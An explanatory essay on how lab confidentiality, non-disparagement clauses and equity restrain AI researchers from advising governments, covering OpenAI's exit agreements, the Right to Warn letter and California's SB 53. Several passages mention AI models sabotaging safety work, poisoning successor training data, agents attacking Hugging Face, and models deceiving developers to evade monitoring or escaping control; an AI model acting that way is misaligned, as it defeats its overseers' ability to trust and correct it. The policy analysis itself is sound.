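# Confidential lab knowledge and outside advice on AI policy

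## What lab researchers know, what binds them, and who asks for their advice

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their staff, and a few outsiders with access, know things about these models that nobody else knows. Governments want that knowledge because they now write laws about these models, appoint panels to assess them and call witnesses to explain them. But contracts keep much of that knowledge inside the companies.

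The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, uses the term "information asymmetries" for this. Developers know which data went into training, which safety problems arose and how a model scored on internal tests, while policymakers often know none of it. In other industries, the state can compel firms to hand over information. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of drug inspectors who enter factories, tax authorities who demand accounts and antitrust officials who subpoena commercial documents. Those powers rest on a settled view of what firms must do. With AI, governments were still working out whether and how to regulate, so they needed inside knowledge before they could decide what to require. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require some reports from labs, but officials still have to ask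 for much of the other information.

### Five kinds of non-public information

Non-public information means facts about a lab's models, incidents, plans or safeguards that the lab has not published. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out questions that labs could answer about the models they run in-house, and compares the benefit of each answer with its risk. This analysis is useful well beyond internal models, because the reasons for wanting a fact and for guarding it vary considerably with the kind of fact.

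Lab researchers know about unreleased models and their test results. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes a similar gap in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back for months a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. Dangerous skills appear in unreleased models first, so a policymaker who sees only the public ones may write rules for outdated risks. Labs keep quiet mostly for commercial reasons, since news of a new training run would alert competitors long before release. Those reasons weaken once the model is out, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs immediately tell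 auditors and regulators how a new model relates to earlier ones, and tell the public after a short delay.

It is harder to decide what labs should disclose about training methods and compute (the processing power a lab has and how it divides it). Training data shapes how a model behaves, so auditors who know nothing about the data have trouble judging the model's safety. Compute figures help outsiders too, because a lab that moves a growing share of its chips from serving customers to running its own research models is probably automating its research. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that labs have legitimate reasons to limit what they share about data, including intellectual property and the security of the model. Charnock and colleagues add that a rival that learns of such a shift in chip use may speed up its own research in response, a reason for confidentiality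 that has nothing to do with one company's profits. They would have labs publish rounded summaries and give the detailed figures to third parties under contract.

The policymaker also wants to know how the lab itself uses AI, including which jobs the models do, how long they work without a human steering them, and what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The fear is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could skew safety research or poison the training data of its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how American and European rules handled internal deployment in 2025 and found gaps that could let internally deployed systems escape oversight, including unclear scope and one-time checks on systems that keep changing. A lab that answers the policymaker's questions reveals how it works, and it may attract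 a regulator's attention if its models run for days with little review.

Incidents are cases in which a model did something harmful or alarming, or nearly did. Legislators ask about these most directly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Labs fear that disclosure will hurt their reputation and, presumably, their position in court. Charnock and colleagues, writing about disclosure of internal practice in general, also worry that a lab under pressure to publish whatever it finds may investigate less thoroughly.

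The case for secrecy is strongest for security weaknesses. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A government would like to know that such vulnerabilities exist and whether the lab has fixed them. Publishing the details would help thieves, and might help a misaligned model that reads about them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards, such as filters that catch a particular attack, from alignment practices, the training that shapes a model's general conduct. A lab can usually describe its alignment practices publicly without revealing how to attack its systems.

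All five kinds involve embarrassment, which is the weakest reason for silence. Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of redaction (removing specified non-public information before publication) fully deals with it, because a regulator who reads the private version may still find the practice it describes inadequate.

### Contracts, secrets and shares

The usual restriction is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information. Employees sign one when they join a lab. Many outsiders sign one too, because the lab would otherwise tell them nothing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats both NDAs and court orders that restrict who may see evidence as ways to share a secret with a limited audience.

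A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. In 2025, Google removed from its published AI principles earlier commitments that excluded weapons and surveillance. If an engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, wrote that this was a mistake, a non-disparagement clause would apply, but an NDA would not, because the principles are public. If the engineer instead posted an unreleased model's score on a coding test without comment, that would break the NDA but probably not the non-disparagement clause, since posting a score alone isn't criticism.

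The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that British staff at DeepMind had signed contracts forbidding them to criticise the company publicly for the rest of their lives (summarised in Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned in October over Google's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026) and chose to ignore the clause. Colleagues then checked their own contracts. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and that new contracts no longer extend it past the end of employment. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force that change. Staff wanted the clause removed from the old contracts too. The evidence is fairly thin, since the newspaper saw one contract and spoke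 to two employees, and nobody has said how many people the clause covers. But it shows that a clause can discourage criticism without a lawsuit. One employee said that even if a court would not enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). British law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever the contract says, but far from all criticism.

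Trade secret law binds people even where their contracts don't cover the information. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Test results, training recipes and product plans can all qualify. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies have taken to suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property law protects AI technology rather poorly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* that OpenAI alleges a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched it to Apple. That dispute is very different from a safety warning, but an engineer who is thinking of taking internal documents to a legislator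 has probably read about suits like it.

Money can restrict researchers more than any of this. Labs pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value, and speaking out can cost staff money if their employer can cancel that equity or block its sale. OpenAI's exit terms, which became public in 2024, worked that way. Equity also matters without any threat, because staff who hold it gain when the company does well.

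Publication review is a less visible restriction. Employees submit draft papers and talks to their employer, who may ask for cuts, delay them or refuse permission. The lab has good reason to check drafts for secrets, but readers can't tell from a published paper whether the employer also cut an unwelcome result.

### Four kinds of adviser

Current employees have the most recent knowledge but the least freedom to speak, and in public they normally speak for their company. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) addressed a House hearing on AI and cybersecurity as vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, and introduced her team by describing its work defending Google and its customers. This made it clear to listeners that her advice was not independent, which is a strength of the testimony.

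Former employees can speak for themselves, within the contracts they signed, but their knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave. A model can go from internal use to public release in six weeks, so what they remember about a lab's safeguards may be misleading after a year. Their knowledge of how its managers treated warnings probably stays accurate longer.

A contracted evaluator works for an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims, and sees whatever the agreement provides. In a February 2026 post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on labs, but they may say that a lab's safety policy lacks a component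 METR recommends, since anyone can check that. Outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid saying that no lab has anything close to a given capability, because a listener could take it as inside information. METR also warns them against betting on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have inside knowledge. An official who calls a METR researcher for an informal opinion will therefore hear less than the researcher knows, as METR intends.

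The last group is outside advisers with a past or present tie to a lab, such as a professor who consults for one, a panel member who used to work at one, or an economist whose grant came from one. Such a tie is a conflict of interest, which is a financial, professional or personal connection that could bias an adviser's judgement or appear to. Appearances count because readers cannot know whether the tie influenced the advice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects proposals for evaluators in the same position, including public declarations of conflicts, pooled funding, rotating assignments and a legal right to publish critical findings. Declarations are the easiest of these to adopt but do the least, because they alert readers to possible bias without showing its direction or size.

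### Four places where the advice lands

Governments or an international body appoint an expert panel to assess evidence and advise. The panel's authority comes from the range of its members and from sources that others can look up, so members have trouble using secret knowledge. A safety report, by contrast, may rest on secret evidence. A lab or an evaluator writes it about particular models and publishes a redacted version. One example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four labs provided private evidence.

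In a government consultation, an agency announces a plan and invites written comments, usually from anyone. In legislative testimony, elected members question a named witness and can ask about things the witness would have left out. An adviser can use several of these outlets. According to its own list of publications, METR commented in October 2024 on a proposed American rule requiring AI developers to report to the Commerce Department, advised the White House science office on its AI action plan in March 2025, and sent its president, Chris Painter, to testify to the Senate on AI agent incidents in September 2026. Between these, it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with inside access. METR could say different things each time, though the people and much of their knowledge were the same.

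### The difficulty, and structured access as a partial answer

Advice based on confidential lab knowledge may be more current than advice based on public facts alone, but readers cannot check it. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, judged that it generally represented the evidence clearly, and commented on what the public version left out. Readers of the public version have to take METR's assessment on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors do such reviews routinely and attest that the redactions are reasonable, which seems a clear improvement on a lab vouching for itself. But readers must then trust the auditor, who needs the lab's goodwill to get access again the next year. The people who know most tend to have the strongest ties to the labs, since their knowledge usually comes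 from those ties.

Charnock and colleagues think labs have only a weak incentive to mislead, because a published statement leaves a written record that regulators can hold against the company later. *An Economy of AI Agents* is less optimistic and compares AI firms to banks, which tend to game their stress tests. The second view looks stronger for the kinds of information discussed here. Regulators can use a written record to catch a false statement only if someone eventually gets inside the company to check it, and Charnock and colleagues list the difficulty of verification as a limitation of their proposal.

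Structured access, the main attempt to open labs' private work to outsiders, now means giving them defined access to models or information under agreed conditions, without general release. It was first proposed as a way to stop misuse. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defined it as building "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", to prevent the user from doing harm with the system, or from copying or altering it to get round the controls. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers could query over the internet while the model stayed on the company's servers. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because the owner can cancel a keycard but cannot take back information once it has been passed on. He also thought structured access could help with oversight by letting academics test the inner workings of a private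 model without having a copy of it.

Bucknall and Trager (2023) took up that second use in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, surveying published papers and interviewing researchers to find out what access safety researchers needed. Simple querying was enough for many model evaluations at the time, but some researchers had dropped whole projects for lack of access, and others could not explain their results because they did not know how the lab had built the model. Bucknall and Trager recommended special research interfaces that would also let trusted outsiders retrain a model and learn more about its size and training data.

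By January 2026 the discussion had turned to what an evaluator needs before a lab releases a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider access to the model, information about it and time separately, since a lab may provide plenty of one and little of another. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At their lowest level of access, the evaluator can query the model and gets minimal information. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest adds full access to the internals and comprehensive information. With more access, testers should miss fewer dangerous capabilities, but more could leak, and an evaluator who works for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one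 to another. The paper's safeguards therefore include NDAs, expiring accounts and document rooms on the lab's premises.

*Frontier AI Auditing* observes that, in practice, the developer still decides how much an outsider sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work deep inside a lab, proposes that both sides settle the evaluator's access rights before the review begins. That would make it harder for a lab to cut off access just after the evaluator had seen something worrying.

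## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Few outsiders knew this, because the agreement also forbade those who signed it to mention it. It came to light after the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the same week. One of them, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned", and hardly any former employee would explain what was going on. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) identified the agreement as the reason for their silence.

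### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, which vests over time. Employees normally assume that vested equity is theirs, like salary already paid, but OpenAI's documents required departing employees to sign a "general release" within 60 days to keep it. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims against the employer, so even someone who read the paperwork closely had little reason to worry.

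The release that people received on leaving was much longer. Besides the waiver, it contained promises never to disparage OpenAI and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who signed was also liable for any damage a breach caused the company. Whistleblower Network News quotes Piper's reading that a former employee might have broken the non-disparagement promise by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor. Since people who signed couldn't say they had, outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

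OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit agreements expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added that "we're just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer whom Vox consulted called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

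One former employee refused to sign the first version of the exit agreement and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then changed the threat. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could sell their shares only in occasional tender offers, which the company organised. In the new papers, OpenAI warned that anyone who didn't sign would be shut out of these sales. The employee would still own the shares but might never be able to sell them. OpenAI could therefore truthfully deny that it had ever taken back anyone's vested equity.

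Sam Altman, the chief executive, made that denial on 18 May, a day after the first article, and apologised for the cancellation provision. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained incorporation documents that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the company that held the equity. They included the 60-day rule and let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain words. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the terms, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, but they make it hard to blame the terms on a stray line in a human resources template.

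### Kokotajlo's refusal and the release of former staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. He estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say about the company, but he wanted to stay free to say it. He was defending his right to criticise OpenAI. He still could not reveal its secrets, because he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

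Within a week of the first article, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the 23 May message in which OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his shares, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign, so his case is good evidence of what a researcher was willing to give up to stay free to speak.

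After the release, OpenAI still had not promised to stop excluding critics from tender offers, though it said it expected former employees to remain eligible to sell. The wording of its messages also varied. One former employee learned that the non-disparagement clause no longer applied, but noticed that the duty to keep the agreement secret apparently still did, and had to ask the company for permission to mention the release.

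This made it hard for outsiders to find out who was free to speak. Volunteers who compiled a list of former staff estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and at first found only five who had publicly reported their release. OpenAI had probably released more people than that, since most had no reason to announce it, and about half a dozen former employees privately told the reporter who broke the story that they were free. The volunteers were most worried about former staff who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety evaluation. Several of them, including Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Chris Painter of METR, replied that they had never signed. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had signed and reported that OpenAI had recently released her.

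Nobody has shown that the agreement changed former employees' advice to governments. But a government that consulted a former OpenAI employee before May 2024 had no way of knowing whether that person had promised never to criticise the company. Officials can take a tie into account if an adviser declares it, but the agreement barred people who signed it from disclosing that it existed.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

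In June 2024, after OpenAI had made fixes to its exit agreements, whistleblowers filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' dealings with investors. They followed up with a letter on 1 July. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, described the case in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

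The main rule they invoked is SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule. As Whistleblower Network News explains, a contract's wording alone can violate it. The SEC can act on an anonymous tip, so the employee doesn't have to breach the contract and wait for a lawsuit. If the SEC imposes more than $1 million in sanctions, the whistleblower may receive 10 to 30% of the money.

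The whistleblowers' lawyers said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive their right to a whistleblower's reward. The lawyers also argued that fixing the contracts did not excuse the old ones. In 2015, the SEC had sanctioned the contractor KBR over a restrictive agreement even though KBR agreed to change the wording and tell former staff about their rights. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers wanted a fine for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make reports that the law shields from retaliation, and that it had already removed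 the non-disparagement terms.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reports that the SEC had responded to the complaint, according to the whistleblowers' lawyer, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No fine or order over the agreements appears to have followed. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because the SEC can investigate a company and drop the matter without announcing either step.

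Senator Chuck Grassley separately wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). The answer would help to show whether the consent requirement had ever stopped anyone.

Even a successful complaint would have only partly helped safety researchers. Rule 21F-17 protects reports to the SEC of possible securities law violations. It covers a researcher who reports, for example, that a company misled investors about a model's dangers, but it does not protect writing a newspaper article or advising an expert panel.

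### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted whistleblowers to be protected even when no law had been broken. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind. The other six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

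The signatories asked advanced AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff speak to the public as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, they would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

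The fourth principle, the most radical, was that employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate anonymous channel existed. The signatories accepted that staff should use such a channel first once it existed, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. This order is sensible, but the letter doesn't settle who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. An employee could sincerely believe that the board had ignored a warning that the board thought it had answered. The letter also doesn't explain how the fourth principle fits with the third, since a test result that reveals a danger may also be a trade secret.

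Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who listed the company's existing channels for raising concerns: an anonymous integrity hotline, question sessions with the board, and a safety committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. The spokesperson also said confidentiality mattered because unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI. That is a fair reason to guard technical details. But every channel listed reached only OpenAI, whereas the signatories had asked for one that also reached regulators and an independent body.

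In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton was sympathetic to the signatories but disappointed that they offered few details. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, he found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Newton thought the signatories' agreements with their employers probably forbade them to say more. The signatories themselves wrote in the letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies.

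The explanation accounts well for missing facts about incidents or tests, but less well for Newton's other complaint, that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. A researcher can usually describe a good testing procedure without revealing how an employer falls short of it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Newton preferred a 165-page paper on the future of AI that came out the same day. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on the superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

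Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he wrote a brainstorming document in 2023 about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability. He sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice at the company. Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but outsiders could not open it. When he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already announced a four-year planning horizon for his team's work.

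He believed the real trouble was a different document, an internal memo in which he called OpenAI's security far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to some board members and received a formal warning from human resources. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him he was being fired rather than warned again because of that earlier warning. The company also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank whom he had told that he expected AGI to become a government project.

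OpenAI disputed part of this. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the security concerns he raised internally, including with the board, "did not lead to his separation". *Ex-OpenAI Employee Reveals Reason For Getting Fired* (NDTV, 2024) reports that the company's spokesperson also said OpenAI shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

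Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that the official reason for firing him was leaking, but they disagree about whether his memo also played a part. Readers can't settle that without the document, the formal warning and whatever OpenAI wrote down when it dismissed him. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed and includes some points against himself, such as that he was not always diplomatic and at first forgot whom he had sent the document to. But he is an interested party, and the company never gave an equally detailed answer. If his description of the document is right, OpenAI defined confidential information very strictly, and did so only after he had shared the text. A colleague who heard about the case might well stop sending drafts to outside experts, even drafts with no secrets in them.

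He also turned down OpenAI's exit terms, so he was free to give the interview. His first equity had not quite vested, but he told Patel that the company had offered him the equity anyway, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed.

### Anthropic's clauses

OpenAI was not alone in using non-disparagement clauses. In mid-2024, a critic of Anthropic claimed, citing private information he would not share, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Several current and former Anthropic employees replied that they were under no such agreement. The denials from current staff were weak evidence, because people at OpenAI had seen the terms only when they left.

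Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed part of the claim. He said Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He acknowledged that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns.

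Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's. An employee who turns down severance loses nothing they already had, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. An employer may also have a decent reason to pay someone it has dismissed not to attack the decision in public, but a much narrower promise would be enough for that. A clause that covers all criticism, and that the employee must keep secret, causes the same trouble as OpenAI's agreements for anyone who later relies on that person's advice.

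### Which restraint matters most

Some researchers think that non-disparagement clauses received too much of the attention. Barnes, who had signed OpenAI's, wrote in 2024 that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. The agreement probably influenced her, but mainly because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word and protect confidential information. In her experience, three other things did more to discourage criticism of labs: confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Hilton similarly argued that people in policy and evaluation jobs already have good reason not to attack particular companies, so the contract may have changed little.

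Events in May and June 2024 give a rough idea of what lifting non-disparagement clauses achieves. OpenAI lifted its clauses on 23 May, and the Right to Warn letter appeared twelve days later. At least one named signatory, Hilton, had been under the agreement until shortly before. The clause may well have kept some people quiet, although Leike and Kokotajlo had spoken out before the release. Yet the criticism that followed was general, as Newton complained, and the obvious reason is that confidentiality agreements were still in force. Former employees could call a lab reckless but couldn't describe the test result that would prove it. For a government that wants facts about models and safeguards, this supports Barnes's view.

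Barnes's own case is weaker evidence about the influence of money, because she had sold her OpenAI equity the year before, partly to avoid a conflict of interest, and she ran an organisation that depended on labs' cooperation. Someone whose savings were mostly in locked shares would probably weigh the threat differently, and the people it silenced most completely are the least likely to have described it. Vox found that most former employees gave in to the pressure to sign. Barnes thought labs should drop non-disparagement clauses and clearly protect staff who report safety concerns, even when a report requires them to disclose confidential information.

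### Where company policies stood in 2026

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The other six, which included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, may have published theirs since. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel. But outsiders can judge such a channel only if they can read its rules, such as whether it covers former staff and contractors, or whether an employee needs permission to approach a regulator.

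OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped non-disparagement clauses from their standard terms by 2024, but British staff at DeepMind were still asking Google in November 2026 to remove lifelong ones from their old contracts. People who leave can also still worry about their equity. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) in July that his vested but locked-up shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to them.

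Jacob Coxon avoided that position at Anthropic by resigning in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his first equity would have vested. He warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. He could give that warning without disclosing anything confidential.

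## Whistleblower law for AI staff: what it protects and what it does not

Coxon's warning needed no legal protection, but an employee who wants to pass on a secret test result needs a law that overrides her contract. Whistleblower law does this for a protected disclosure, a report whose content and recipient qualify it for protection from retaliation. An employee may therefore be safe if she gives a document to a prosecutor, but lose her job for giving it to a professor writing a report for governments.

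The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has mostly protected staff one industry at a time, often after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Congress has not yet passed such a law for AI staff, but California's, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

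### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to publish and report safety information, but it also adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The chapter applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, presumably because labs seldom publish how much computing power they use. More companies have probably passed that threshold since.

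The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (its learned numbers) that leads to injury or loss of property, and a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

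LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but finds the definition unclear. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one might cover only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

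SB 53's definition of a protected employee leaves out contractors, although labs often hire them to attack models in search of flaws and to run safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for a single lab might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The law doesn't protect staff of outside evaluators either. The definition doesn't mention former employees, the people OpenAI's exit agreements silenced.

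Employees outside risk roles have weaker but still useful protection under an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to deal with it. SB 53 created new legal duties, which gave these employees more violations to report. For example, section 1102.5 would protect a marketing manager who reported that her lab had hidden a serious incident from the state, but it wouldn't protect her for reporting a dangerous plan that was lawful.

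### What covered employees may report, and to whom

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe", even if mistakenly, that her information shows either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

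The transparency rules are easier to apply. They forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. LawAI points out that employees can, for the first time, correct what their company says about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

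SB 53 protects reports to four kinds of recipient: the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

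Few outsiders will read these reports. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain them through California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary containing only anonymised and combined data. An expert panel could learn from it how many people had complained, but probably not which model they had complained about.

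Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to whoever filed a report. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses, so the board can't easily claim ignorance. But LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify who wrote a report, especially if few people may use the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed her.

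### What happens if the lab retaliates

SB 53 forbids a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, this ban applies before anyone has made a report. The developer must also remind covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them each year.

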